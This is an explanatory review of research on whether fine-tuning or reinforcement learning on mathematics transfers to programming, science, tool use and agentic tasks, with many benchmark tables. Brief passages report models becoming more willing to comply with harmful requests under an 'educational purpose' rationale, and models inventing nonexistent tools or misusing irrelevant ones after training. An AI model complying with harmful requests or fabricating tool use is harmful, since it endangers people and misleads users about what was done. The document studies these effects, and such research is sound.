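The two middle schedules used the same amount of text and the same number of updates, but training on about 2,500 solutions eight times worked much better than training on 20,480 once, with a difference of 13 points on GPQA. This is surprising if SFT works by memorising, since repetition should make memorising easier and transfer worse. Scores did fall on most tests, including mathematics, when training was much more aggressive, with twice the learning rate, no learning-rate decay, and 16 passes.

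Solution quality also made a large difference. Even after the full eight passes on NuminaMath, whose solutions are of lower quality, scores fell from 37.5% to 20.4% on LiveCodeBench and from 77.8% to 74.8% on MATH500.

Ren and colleagues also removed the thinking from Qwen3-32B's responses and trained on the short final solutions alone. The AIME score rose only to 17.0% and the LiveCodeBench score to 40.3%, so most of the gain in mathematics and programming depended on the long chain of thought. The IFEval score was higher without it, at 71.7%, whereas Huan and colleagues' SFT on short solutions cut IFEval to 41.4%.

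A model can evidently learn much of the same general skill from long solutions in either mathematics or programming. SFT on programming solutions raised the AIME score to 60.3%, not far below the 66.0% from SFT on a similar number of mathematics solutions. The programming solutions helped more on LiveCodeBench, raising the score to 66.9%, compared with 55.1% for mathematics.

Stronger models benefited more. Trained on the same solutions, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gained only 1.9 points on LiveCodeBench and 8.8 on GPQA, compared with 17.6 and 19.2 for the larger Qwen model. Ren and colleagues report marginal gains or losses for weaker models, which tended to copy the length of the solutions but not the useful reasoning. Factors other than size also matter. InternLM2.5-20B, a larger model from another family, gained about 20 points on GPQA and 8 on LiveCodeBench, but lost 4 on IFEval.

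The larger Qwen model's gains in programming and science exceed the 10.9 and 15.1 points that Huan and colleagues found after RL. SFT on mathematics can therefore produce broad gains at least as large as those from a typical RL experiment. This doesn't prove that SFT transfers better, because the teams used different problems and measured different starting scores for the same base model, and the RL run might also have improved with more training.

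Along with those gains, SFT on long solutions made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Their reasoning sometimes justified complying on the grounds that the request had an educational purpose. The effect was much smaller when the solutions contained no thinking.

### The same solutions, two base models

Cheng, Huang and colleagues used SFT as well as RL on Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT. They trained both models for one and a half passes on 40,000 solutions that Qwen3-32B had written for Huan and colleagues' problems. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

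| Test | Qwen base | Qwen SFT | Qwen RL | Gemma base | Gemma SFT | Gemma RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 30.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 49.6 | 65.0 |
| HeadQA | 36.1 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 39.2 | 34.3 | 38.7 |
| MC-TACO | 50.0 | 66.7 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 67.4 | 68.1 |
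| ToolUse | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |
| HaluEval | 35.8 | 0.0 | 29.1 | 61.2 | 0.0 | 60.2 |
| WildGuardTest (refusing harmful requests) | 74.0 | 24.5 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 48.9 | 75.9 |

After SFT, Gemma scored lower on all 14 tests outside mathematics. Qwen scored lower on ten and higher on four, including GPQA, where it gained more from SFT than from RL. Gemma also improved less on mathematics, with its AIME score rising by less than 6 points while Qwen's rose by almost 49.

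Some of these losses must reflect how the models answered. HaluEval requires a "yes" or "no" answer, so a score of exactly zero can't come from bad judgement alone. On ToolUse and WildGuardTest, responses were limited to 4,096 tokens, and the SFT models ran with thinking enabled, so they may often have reached the limit before answering.

HeadQA and MC-TACO avoid this problem because neither required a written answer. SFT looks far less destructive on these two tests. Qwen's scores after SFT and RL differed by at most about 3 points. Gemma lost 9.1 points on MC-TACO after SFT, but it also lost 8.4 after RL. Gemma did clearly worse with SFT only on HeadQA, where it lost 4.9 points, compared with 0.5 after RL. The loss in programming is harder to dismiss, because LiveCodeBench allowed more than 32,000 tokens per response and both models still dropped by at least 10 points.

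Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain the difference between SFT and RL with a mathematical model of how training changes a language model's choice of strategy. Suppose the base model attempts a type of problem by listing cases 60% of the time, by algebra 30% and by guessing 10%. Listing cases and algebra both solve every training problem, but the stronger model's solutions always use algebra.

- RL rewards both successful strategies. In the limit, the model stops guessing and keeps the other two in their original proportions, so it lists cases 67% of the time and uses algebra 33% of the time.
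- SFT rewards only the strategy in the solutions. In the limit, the model uses algebra every time.

If a related programming task requires listing cases, RL slightly raises the chance that the model chooses the right strategy, and SFT reduces it to zero. If the task requires algebra, SFT works better. The effect of SFT therefore depends on whether the training solutions use strategies that are useful elsewhere, while RL changes the base model's choice of strategy less.

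The proof assumes that the training problems share no features and that training continues until the model stops changing. Real SFT runs of one and a half passes over the data end long before that. Ren and colleagues also found that transfer improved as SFT continued, whereas a simple reading of the theory predicts more forgetting. The finding and the theory are compatible if long solutions contain many strategies, such as checking and backtracking, that also work in other subjects.

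Cheng, Huang and colleagues attribute Gemma's larger loss to the source of the solutions, Qwen3-32B. It comes from the same family as the Qwen model, so its strategies are probably closer to what that model would have chosen anyway. But Gemma was also already instruction-trained, so it had more to lose. Ren and colleagues found substantial transfer late in training with Gemma3-27B-Base, a larger pretrained model, so using SFT or a Gemma model does not rule out broad gains.

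### What survives of the original claim

In these experiments, SFT did more than make the model memorise answers. Qwen3-14B-Base gained 13 to 19 points on GPQA in all three teams' SFT runs on long solutions. GPQA tests graduate-level science, so memorised answers to mathematics problems could not have helped. Programming and instruction following also improved with enough passes through good solutions.

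The claim that RL generalises also needs qualification. In Cheng, Huang and colleagues' experiment, RL lowered six of Qwen's 14 scores outside mathematics and ten of Gemma's, though nine of Gemma's ten losses were under 5 points. Results also differ between studies of the same base model. After RL on nearly the same problems, Huan and colleagues measured 55.7% on AIME 2024 and a slight gain on IFEval, while Cheng, Huang and colleagues measured 33.1% on AIME 2024 and a loss of almost 7 points on IFEval.

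The evidence best supports a narrower claim, that SFT disrupts a model's behaviour outside mathematics much more than RL does when training is short and the solutions come from another model. Programming is the clearest case, because both teams that compared the methods directly found that LiveCodeBench scores rose after RL and fell after SFT on the same Qwen model. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that the fall may be temporary. A test of whether any advantage of RL remains would need to train one base model on one set of problems with each method until scores stop improving, and include a run of SFT on the model's own solutions.

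## Experiments with tools, web pages and other agentic tasks

In nearly all the experiments so far, the model read a question and wrote a single response. An agent also has to call tools, read their output and decide what to do next.

Several teams have trained models to do mathematics using a tool or a web page, then tested them on other tasks. The models practised operating the tool or page as well as doing mathematics, and practice at operating it seems to explain more of the gains on agentic tests than the mathematics does. Training on mathematics without this practice has had mixed effects. It helped models navigate websites in one supervised experiment, but made a model more likely to call nonexistent tools in an RL experiment.

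### Answering questions with Python

In the simplest of these experiments, the task is still to answer a question, but the model can run programs along the way. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, used RL to train two pretrained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics alone, with a Python interpreter as a tool. (This team, led from the Chinese company Meituan, is separate from the NVIDIA team behind AceReason-Nemotron.)

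The model first writes its reasoning, then a tool call containing a Python program. An isolated environment runs the program and adds the output to the text. The model can then reason further, call Python again, or finish with a boxed answer. The team initially allowed up to 5 tool turns per problem and raised the limit to 10 later in training.

The reward has two parts. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. A valid tool-call format earns 1 point, a format with minor faults earns 0, and an unusable one loses 1. A wrong answer therefore scores 0 in a valid format and −2 in an unusable one, so the model can raise its reward by learning the format before it can solve many problems. In one run, the format score rose from 0.3 to 1.0, and the average number of turns rose from 1.6 to 4.

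The team tested the models on GPQA, on TheoremQA, which asks questions that require theorems, and on WebInstruct, which covers subjects from physics to philosophy. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Model | MATH500 | GPQA | TheoremQA | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, instruction-trained, no tool | 51.9 | 32.4 | 41.4 | 60.4 |
| 7B, instruction-trained, Python | 18.0 | 28.5 | 35.2 | 52.3 |
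| 7B, after RL, Python | 86.0 | 35.6 | 50.3 | 73.6 |
| 32B, instruction-trained, no tool | 43.1 | 38.6 | 48.2 | 68.5 |
| 32B, instruction-trained, Python | 37.0 | 35.1 | 42.8 | 61.9 |
| 32B, after RL, Python | 93.8 | 46.4 | 57.4 | 82.3 |

When both models can use Python, the 7-billion-parameter model trained by RL beats the instruction-trained one by 7 points on GPQA and 21 on WebInstruct. But Python lowered the instruction-trained model's score on all four tests, even MATH500, where a calculation tool should help, so that model evidently had trouble with the interface. The RL-trained model with Python beats the instruction-trained model without tools by only 3 points on GPQA and 13 on WebInstruct.

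Even the scores without tools look too low. On MATH500, the 32-billion-parameter model scores 9 points below the smaller one, which suggests that answer format or something else in the testing lowered its score. The rows also don't compare the same model before and after RL, because RL started from pretrained models and the comparison models are instruction-trained.

Chen and colleagues at Meituan also trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems but without parts of their method. The model scored 60.2% on WebInstruct without the two-part reward, and 61.4% without the template that separates reasoning, tool calls and results. Both scores are close to the 60.4% of the instruction-trained model without tools. The format and reward thus mattered a great deal, and removing either one also lowered the AIME 2024 score from 50.5% to 37.5%.

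Some of what the model learned is useful in any subject that involves calculation. For example, in a chemistry problem about a gas that breaks down into two others, the model wrote a short program to check that its calculated pressures gave the stated equilibrium constant. Accuracy also rose in philosophy, which usually involves much less calculation, so access to a calculator can't fully explain the improvement.

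Microsoft's *rStar2-Agent* (2025) allows a proper comparison of a model before and after RL. Its developers first used SFT to teach Qwen3-14B-Base to follow instructions, chat and call functions, without training it on mathematical reasoning. They then trained it with RL on 42,000 mathematics problems, with Python as a tool. Its score rose from 3.3% to 80.6% on AIME 2024 and from 42.1% to 60.9% on GPQA Diamond.

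The science gain is large, but Python may have contributed little to it. Huan and colleagues raised the same pretrained model's score by 15 points using RL on mathematics without tools.

### Tools that were absent from training

*rStar2-Agent* tested whether a model that learns to run Python while solving mathematics problems also gets better at using other tools. The model's score on the third version of BFCL, the function-calling test, fell from 63.1% to 60.8% during RL on mathematics.

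This is surprising because the training favoured careful tool use. The model made 32 attempts at each problem, and the developers kept 16 for training. Among the successful attempts, they were more likely to keep those with few tool errors. However, the model had already learned from 165,000 examples of function calls during SFT. Its score before RL was slightly above the 61.5% scored by Alibaba's own instruction-trained model of the same size, so more practice at writing calls may have helped little.

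Choi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *MENTOR*, found a large gain in a model that started with weaker tool skills. They trained four small Qwen models to solve mathematics problems using 12 calculator functions, such as addition, square root and rounding. A much larger Qwen model solved the same problems to provide reference solutions, and the team kept only the correct ones. Their reward had three parts:

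- 0.7 for the correct answer
- 0.3 for using the same set of functions as the larger model, in any order
- 0.1 if every function call ran without an error.

They compared this method with SFT on the larger model's solutions and with RL that rewarded only the answer. The tests used tools absent from the training, namely the functions in BFCL's fourth version and a search tool for answering questions from Wikipedia. These are the scores, in per cent, for the two larger models:

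| Model and test | Before | SFT | RL, answer reward only | RL, MENTOR reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 21.3 | 22.5 | 26.1 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BFCL overall | 26.4 | 26.5 | 32.9 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BFCL multi-turn | 3.9 | 4.0 | 14.1 | 14.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Wikipedia search | 14.1 | 14.6 | 18.9 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 39.1 | 41.5 | 45.2 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, BFCL overall | 41.4 | 42.2 | 42.8 | 43.4 |
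| Qwen3-8B, BFCL multi-turn | 35.5 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, Wikipedia search | 31.8 | 34.1 | 34.8 | 35.4 |

When trained with the answer reward alone, the Qwen2.5 model gained 10 points on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, but it also gained about 10 points on one group of single-turn tasks. Much of the multi-turn gain could therefore come from better individual function calls rather than better planning. Qwen3-8B was already much better at multi-turn tasks and gained only about 3 points.

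Choi and colleagues conclude that RL transfers to new tools better than SFT, but their SFT was very light. They made one pass through about 1,270 solutions, trained only a small set of added parameters, and used a tenth of their RL learning rate. Huan and colleagues, by contrast, used a much higher learning rate for SFT than for RL. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, SFT barely changed the Qwen2.5 model's scores, even in mathematics, so the comparison provides little evidence about what SFT could achieve.

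The experiment with the answer reward also makes it harder to attribute the gains to practice with the calculator. Under that reward, the Qwen2.5 model used its tools less and less during training, yet it gained almost as much on BFCL as the model trained with the MENTOR reward. A little early practice may have been enough to teach it to write valid calls. The gain may instead have come from RL more generally, which also seems to be why training on chat prompts improved a small model's programming.

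Valid tool calls matter a lot for small models. Before training, about 32% of the calls that Choi and colleagues' small model made were invalid, compared with 1.7% for the larger reference model. The small model's accuracy was 73.2% without an invalid call and 43.4% with one, while the larger model's accuracy was only half a point lower with one. Harder problems may cause both invalid calls and wrong answers, so the calls may not explain the whole drop. Still, a model that can't recover from a failed call will struggle with tasks that require many calls.

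*ROSS* (AllSpark Team, 2026) reports a small gain in tool use from mathematics solutions alone. The team first trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a recent Alibaba model, by RL on 3,000 mathematics problems. They then collected correct solutions that the model wrote during that training. Another language model marked the sound and useful passages, and the team used SFT to train the Qwen model to reproduce them.

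The score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks was 44.1% after RL and 45.6% after the extra SFT. The model had no tools during either stage. The developers do not give a BFCL score for the original model, so these figures show the effect of the extra SFT but not of RL on mathematics. The 1.5-point gain is also small enough that the experiment would need to be repeated to confirm it.

RL on mathematics left the original model's LiveCodeBench score almost unchanged, from 57.2% to 56.8%, and raised its score on OJBench, another programming test, from 22.2% to 25.7%. The amount of training was modest and raised the model's average in mathematics by only 2.4 points.

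### Mathematics problems inside web pages

Using a web page requires more of an agent than using a calculator, which returns one clean result. The agent must find the relevant text, choose where to click and notice whether the click worked. Choi and colleagues left web environments out of their study because failures of perception or navigation would have made the effects of their rewards hard to measure.

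Amazon's *Portable Reasoning* describes an experiment that put mathematics problems into this setting. Each problem appeared on a page with a box for the answer, and the model had to read the question, click on the box, type its answer and submit it. The model could also attempt the same problem as ordinary text, so the researchers could compare its performance in the two settings.

The model did much better with text than with web pages. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, its accuracy was high in text but fell sharply on the web page. There, the model often described the input box and said it would type the answer, without working through the problem. The researchers also tried adding the question's text to the prompt to check whether the model was misreading the page, but they do not report the results.

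This failure is evidence against automatic transfer, because the model could solve the problems but didn't when it had to act. Amazon suggests that earlier training for efficient action had suppressed the model's long reasoning, so it wrote only short descriptions of the next click.

The researchers then trained the model with RL on the page itself. The model made its own attempts and received a reward only if it submitted the correct answer. After about one pass through a few thousand problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, the gap between its performance on text and on the page had shrunk drastically. The model also improved on questions from MMLU, a test covering subjects such as history, law and medicine, when they appeared on similar pages.

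The simplest explanation for the gain on MMLU is that the model practised using the web page. Answering a history question there requires the same reading, clicking, typing and submitting as a mathematics problem. If the model had stopped reasoning whenever it saw a page, rewards for correct answers would train it to reason again, and the subject of the questions might hardly matter. RL on history questions in the same interface would help to show whether mathematics works better than other subjects, but Amazon describes no such experiment.

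Amazon gives no scores for these results, so readers can't judge the size of the gains. Its researchers later added programming, charts, tables and science questions to the training. They found that this broader training made an agent better at real tasks on websites, where it handled pop-up windows and checked the page before answering. An agent trained directly on website tasks was more likely to stop too early or scroll aimlessly. Because the broader training covered several subjects, the improvement can't be attributed to mathematics alone.

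### Separating mathematics from practice

Training on tool use without mathematics is one way to measure how much direct practice helps. *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RL on synthetic tool-use tasks, which raised the BFCL v3 score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 54.1% to 57.2% and that of the 14-billion-parameter model from 56.5% to 59.9%.

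In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by RL on artificial tool-use tasks. Its score on a set of BFCL multi-turn tasks rose from 13.6% to 23.5%. Choi and colleagues found about the same gain in the same model after RL on mathematics with a calculator. The comparison is rough because the two teams measured different starting scores, but it gives no sign that the mathematics added anything beyond practice in using tools.

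Better scores on such tests can hide a new tendency to invent or misuse tools. Yin, Sha and colleagues also tested for this by writing requests that require particular tools, such as asking for the current time in a named village, and then withholding the tool. In one version, the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response is to say that the request can't be met. A language model judged whether each response instead invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

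Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 34.8% of the requests with no tools and 54.7% of those with an irrelevant tool. After RL on tool use, it failed 90.2% and 100%. When the researchers repeated the training without requiring the model to reason before each call, the failure rates rose only to 41.4% and 63.6%. The reasoning step therefore seems to cause most of the increase, although the model trained without it also learned less about using tools.

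The team then trained a model by RL on GSM8K, without tools. As the model got better at mathematics, it failed both versions of the test more often. Mathematics training alone can evidently change how a model uses tools, in this case for the worse. Yin, Sha and colleagues suggest that rewarding confident chains of reasoning teaches a model to fill gaps by making up something plausible.

Other results for mathematics without tools are less consistent. Cheng, Huang and colleagues' Qwen model got worse at writing tool calls after RL on mathematics, but their Gemma model got better. The extra SFT in *ROSS* produced its largest improvement, 3 points, on BFCL tasks in which a needed function was missing, although the GSM8K result might suggest the opposite.

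The most direct test of how mathematical training data affects agents on multi-step tasks used SFT instead of RL. *Breaking the Data Barrier* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that can read images, to operate websites and phone apps from screenshots. One version trained only on about 56,000 examples of these tasks. Other versions first trained on different material, such as 150,000 mathematics problems with text solutions.

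They tested the models on WebArena, where an agent carries out tasks on working copies of websites, and AndroidWorld, where it uses phone apps. These are some of the success rates, in per cent:

| Earlier training | WebArena | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| Mathematics, medium difficulty | 10.9 | 14.4 |
| Mathematics, olympiad problems | 8.5 | 13.1 |
| Predicting what programs do | 9.0 | 14.9 |
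| Knowledge about using the web | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Conversations about images | 9.0 | 12.6 |
| Understanding interface screenshots | 7.1 | 14.0 |

The medium-difficulty mathematics problems produced the highest score on WebArena, although they contained no images, clicks or web pages. In one example, the agent had to post a question on Reddit, and both the mathematics-trained model and the one without earlier training went to the wrong page. The mathematics-trained model detected that the page had no submit button and found another way to post, while the other model kept scrolling up and down.

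Almost any earlier training helped. Training on conversations about images raised the WebArena score by 2.8 points, more than half the 4.7-point gain from the best mathematics set, and Olympiad problems helped less than those conversations did. The version without earlier training also had much less training overall, which may explain some of its disadvantage regardless of subject matter. AndroidWorld has only a little over 100 tasks, so a gain of 5.4 points is about six more successes.

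Mathematical content may therefore help agents, but this experiment suggests that its advantage over other material is small. All the models remained weak, and the best in this table failed about 85% of the phone tasks. Zhang, Ding and colleagues trained the models on written solutions, so RL on the same problems could have a different effect.

### Longer tasks

The hardest agentic tests require dozens of actions. Three of the best known are SWE-bench (repairing real software), Terminal-Bench (working from a command line) and τ-bench (serving customers while following a company's rules). A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found none comparing scores on any of the three before and after an RL stage on mathematics alone. Companies publish scores on these tests for their leading agents, but they train those agents on mixed data.

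The nearest comparison is an experiment that used office work instead of mathematics for training. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars, web browsers and command lines. None involved software engineering. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 turns.

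The original model rarely completed these tasks, so RL with a pass-or-fail reward would have had few successes to reinforce. The team first used SFT on 3,000 good attempts by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6. They then used RL with partial credit, so that an attempt meeting eight of ten conditions scored 0.8. Poor attempts could also receive a small reward for using several tools and finishing normally.

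The scores, in per cent, were:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New office tasks | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 22.2 | 31.8 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| BFCL v4 | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 20.5 | 26.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 44.9 | 47.7 |

The model improved at software engineering without being trained on it, so practice on long tasks can transfer to a different kind of work. To find out why, Mehta and colleagues compared its attempts at 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks before and after training. The share of attempts that included a formal test of the software rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. The average number of lines the model added fell from 416 to 112, and it spent less effort looking up information it had already seen.

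These habits resemble the checking and self-correction that researchers often credit for transfer from mathematics. In office work, though, the model practised them while acting: it had to check whether files had the right contents, repair failed steps and keep track of the original goal. Solving mathematics problems in text gives a model no practice with files or failed commands.

Mehta and colleagues trained the model only once. They also did not measure the effects of SFT and RL separately, so some of the gain may come from copying Kimi K2.6 rather than from RL. The office tasks included using the command line, which agents do constantly in Terminal-Bench and in most software repair, so some of the gain there may come from practicing the same skill.

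## What changes inside the model and in its reasoning

Researchers have two main explanations for why RL on mathematics transfers. One is that RL changes a model so little that it keeps its other abilities. The other is that RL strengthens habits, such as checking a result, that are useful in almost any subject.

Both explanations could be true. A small disturbance could explain why a model got no worse at following instructions, but not why RL on mathematics raised the LiveCodeBench score of Qwen3-14B-Base by 11 points. A copy of the model left unchanged has no disturbance, and its score doesn't improve.

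### Three measures of drift

Huan and colleagues measured how far RL, SFT on long solutions and SFT on short solutions had each moved Qwen3-14B-Base.

Their first measure uses activations, the numbers each layer of the network computes as it processes a text. A layer produces thousands of these, so they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. They kept two directions, averaged the model's position along them over all layers, and calculated the distance between the positions before and after training. A small distance suggests the model still represents the text much as it did before.

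The second measure, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token. If the base model gives token *x* the probability *p*(*x*) and the trained model gives it *q*(*x*), then:

KL divergence = sum over all tokens of *p*(*x*) × ln(*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*))

The result is zero if the two models agree exactly. Swapping *p* and *q* gives a somewhat different number. Suppose the base model is equally likely to continue with "So" or "Wait". The divergence is about 0.09 if training changes the split to 70–30, and about 0.37 if it changes to 86–14.

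Those two values are close to what Huan and colleagues found on MATH500, where the divergence was 0.084 after RL and 0.372 after SFT on short solutions. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, it was 0.019 after RL and 0.283 after SFT. RL therefore changed the model's output much less on instructions than on mathematics, while SFT changed it by nearly the same amount on both.

The third measure is token rank shift. The trained model writes a response, and the researchers look up where the base model would have ranked each token. If the trained model's first choice was the base model's fourth, the shift is 3. The average shift was 0.98 after RL and 10.6 after SFT on short solutions.

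One test problem gives the relative weights of imaginary objects called treeks, squigs and goolees, and asks how many treeks weigh as much as one squig. The RL model and an SFT model both correctly answered three. Only 15 tokens in the RL model's response had changed rank, including "define" and "add". In the SFT model's response, 390 tokens had changed rank, including "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", because the model found the answer early and then kept rechecking it. The counts exaggerate the difference, since a longer response has more tokens that can change rank.

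### Where the activation measure fails

If movement in the activations caused the losses outside mathematics, models that moved equally far should have lost about equally. On the four non-reasoning tests (IFEval, CoQA, MC-TACO and HaluEval) they did not:

| Model | Activation shift | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 0 | 45.7 |
| After RL | 36.9 | 53.2 |
| After SFT on long solutions | 38.2 | 21.1 |
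| After SFT on short solutions | 113.7 | 29.0 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, not thinking | 129.8 | 70.1 |

The distance that training moves a model's activations doesn't show whether the change is useful or damaging. RL and SFT on long solutions moved them almost the same distance, but the resulting scores were 32 points apart. The activations of Alibaba's own instruction-trained model moved furthest, and it scored best. Its training covered far more than mathematics, so much of that movement probably came from learning to do other tasks well.

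The released models in the audit include similar exceptions. S1.1-32B, trained by SFT, shifted by only 7.5 on these tests, but its IFEval score fell from 79.1% to 52.8%. General-Reasoner, trained by RL from Qwen3-14B-Base, shifted by 64.8 and improved on both IFEval and HaluEval. RL produced smaller shifts than SFT on mathematics and on the other reasoning tests, so the measure has some value, but it doesn't explain the gap on non-reasoning tests. All of this evidence is correlational, because Huan and colleagues did not vary drift while holding the rest of training fixed.

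Changes in the parameters explain even less. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* examined the same three models and found that each training method changed about 98% of the parameters counted, by nearly the same total amount. This is surprising because SFT used a learning rate 50 times higher. The analysis also counts only 1.44 billion changed parameters in a model with about 14 billion, so its figures need checking before anyone relies heavily on them.

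### Why on-policy training stays close to the base model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a measure that does predict forgetting. They trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with GRPO or SFT under a range of settings. They then gave each copy six unrelated tests, including IFEval and HumanEval.

As the RL models improved on the new task, their scores on the other tests hardly changed. SFT could reach similar performance on the new task, but only with substantial losses on the other tests, and these were largest after training on mathematics. The RL result shows that the models kept their abilities, but it is not evidence of positive transfer because the other scores did not generally rise.

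Shenfeld and colleagues compared possible causes of forgetting with an experiment that took little compute to repeat. They trained a small network to recognise digits and items of clothing, then trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for a picture of a 4, so the network could succeed in many ways. They measured forgetting by how much worse the network became at recognising clothing.

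The KL divergence from the original network, measured only on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Changes in activations accounted for 52% to 55%, and changes in parameters for 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%. The weaker result for activations is consistent with the failure of the activation measure in Huan and colleagues' results.

A strong correlation could still have another cause, so the team ran two experiments to test for causation. In the first, they calculated which set of correct labels was closest to the network's existing output and used SFT to train it on those labels. The network forgot less than it did with RL. In the second, they used SFT to train a model on the output of an RL-trained model, and it kept as much of its earlier ability as the RL-trained model had. These experiments are good causal evidence that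 the answers a model learns to give affect forgetting more than the choice between RL and SFT does.

RL differs from ordinary SFT both in using the model's own text and in penalising wrong attempts. On the chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues tested each combination of these features:

| Method | Source of the text | Penalises wrong answers? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | the model itself | yes | low |
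| 1–0 Reinforce | the model itself | no | low |
| SimPO | outside sources | yes | high |
| SFT | outside sources | no | high |

The penalties made little difference, so the benefit seems to come from training on the model's own text.

The earlier example helps show why. In it, a model lists cases 60% of the time, uses algebra 30% of the time and guesses the other 10%. If RL removes only the guesses, the KL divergence of the new mixture from the old one is −ln(0.9), or about 0.11. If SFT makes the model always use algebra, the divergence is −ln(0.3), or about 1.20.

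Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the smallest change that gives a model perfect accuracy is always to drop its failed answers and keep the rest in their original proportions. They also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the successful solution closest to the original model, among those the model can represent. The proof measures KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting. This mismatch is minor, because the direction used in the proof still accounted for 93% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment.

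The team has no explanation of why a large change on the new task damages old abilities, and the theory does not explain large gains either. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems with SFT on long solutions and with GRPO, using the same number of updates. GRPO raised the LiveCodeBench score from 37.5% to 44.0%, and SFT raised it to 55.1%. On GPQA Diamond, GRPO reached 51.2% and SFT reached 63.3%. GRPO, which should stay closer to the base model, produced the smaller gains, although Ren and colleagues did not measure drift or match the total computation.

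### A number game that improves programming

The reasoning habits that researchers most often propose to explain transfer are backtracking, checking and breaking a problem into parts. A model backtracks when it abandons a failed approach and returns to an earlier point. It checks when it tests a result against the problem's conditions.

Checking can work almost the same way in a proof and in a program. A proof might divide both sides of an equation by *a* − *b*, which is invalid if *a* equals *b*, so a careful solver treats that case separately. A program that calculates an average divides a total by the number of items in a list, and crashes if the list is empty. Someone in the habit of checking whether a divisor can be zero will find both mistakes.

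To separate such habits from mathematical knowledge, Ren and colleagues used Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. To make 26 from 3, 5 and 7, a player might try 3 × 5 + 7, get 22, and then try 3 × 7 + 5, which works. The game requires search and checking but no geometry, algebra or programming.

They trained Qwen3-14B-Base by SFT on about 20,000 Countdown puzzles with long solutions by Qwen3-32B, and compared it with models trained on mathematics. The scores, in per cent, were:

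| Test | Before SFT | Countdown, long solutions | Mathematics, no thinking | Mathematics, long solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.7 | 41.7 | 17.0 | 66.0 |
| MATH500 | 77.8 | 91.5 | 82.4 | 95.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 43.8 | 40.3 | 55.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 44.1 | 53.0 | 48.3 | 63.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | 61.8 | 65.4 | 69.1 | 74.4 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 61.3 | 71.7 | 68.9 |

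Reasoning about a toy game helped far more on AIME than polished solutions to real mathematics problems did, and slightly more on programming and science. The polished solutions helped more on instruction following and on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge.

Because the researchers chose the training data, this is causal evidence that training on long Countdown solutions can improve performance in mathematics, programming and science, even though the solutions teach little about those subjects. It doesn't show which feature of the solutions caused the improvement. They contained backtracking and checking, but they were also long and came from a stronger model, and nobody removed one habit at a time to test its effect.

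Training on the game alone doesn't seem to be enough. When Li, Pan and colleagues used RL to train a smaller pretrained model on Countdown, without worked solutions, its HumanEval score fell from 70% to 24%. Changes in answer format may explain much of that drop, but the contrast suggests that the written reasoning was mostly responsible for the result in Ren and colleagues' experiment.

Longer responses alone aren't enough to raise scores either. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the same Countdown solutions. A quarter of the way through training, its average LiveCodeBench response had grown from about 950 tokens to 24,000, while its score had fallen from 9.1% to 6.7%. Its AIME score hardly changed throughout the run. InternLM2.5-20B is larger than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model but started out much weaker at mathematics, and its AIME score rose only from 1.7% to 2.3%.

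After SFT on long mathematics solutions, the smallest Qwen model copied the form of checking its answers without doing the checks. On a number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then repeated dozens of times that it should check 17, 53 and 71, until it ran out of space. The 14-billion-parameter model checked each candidate, confirmed the result by another method and stopped.

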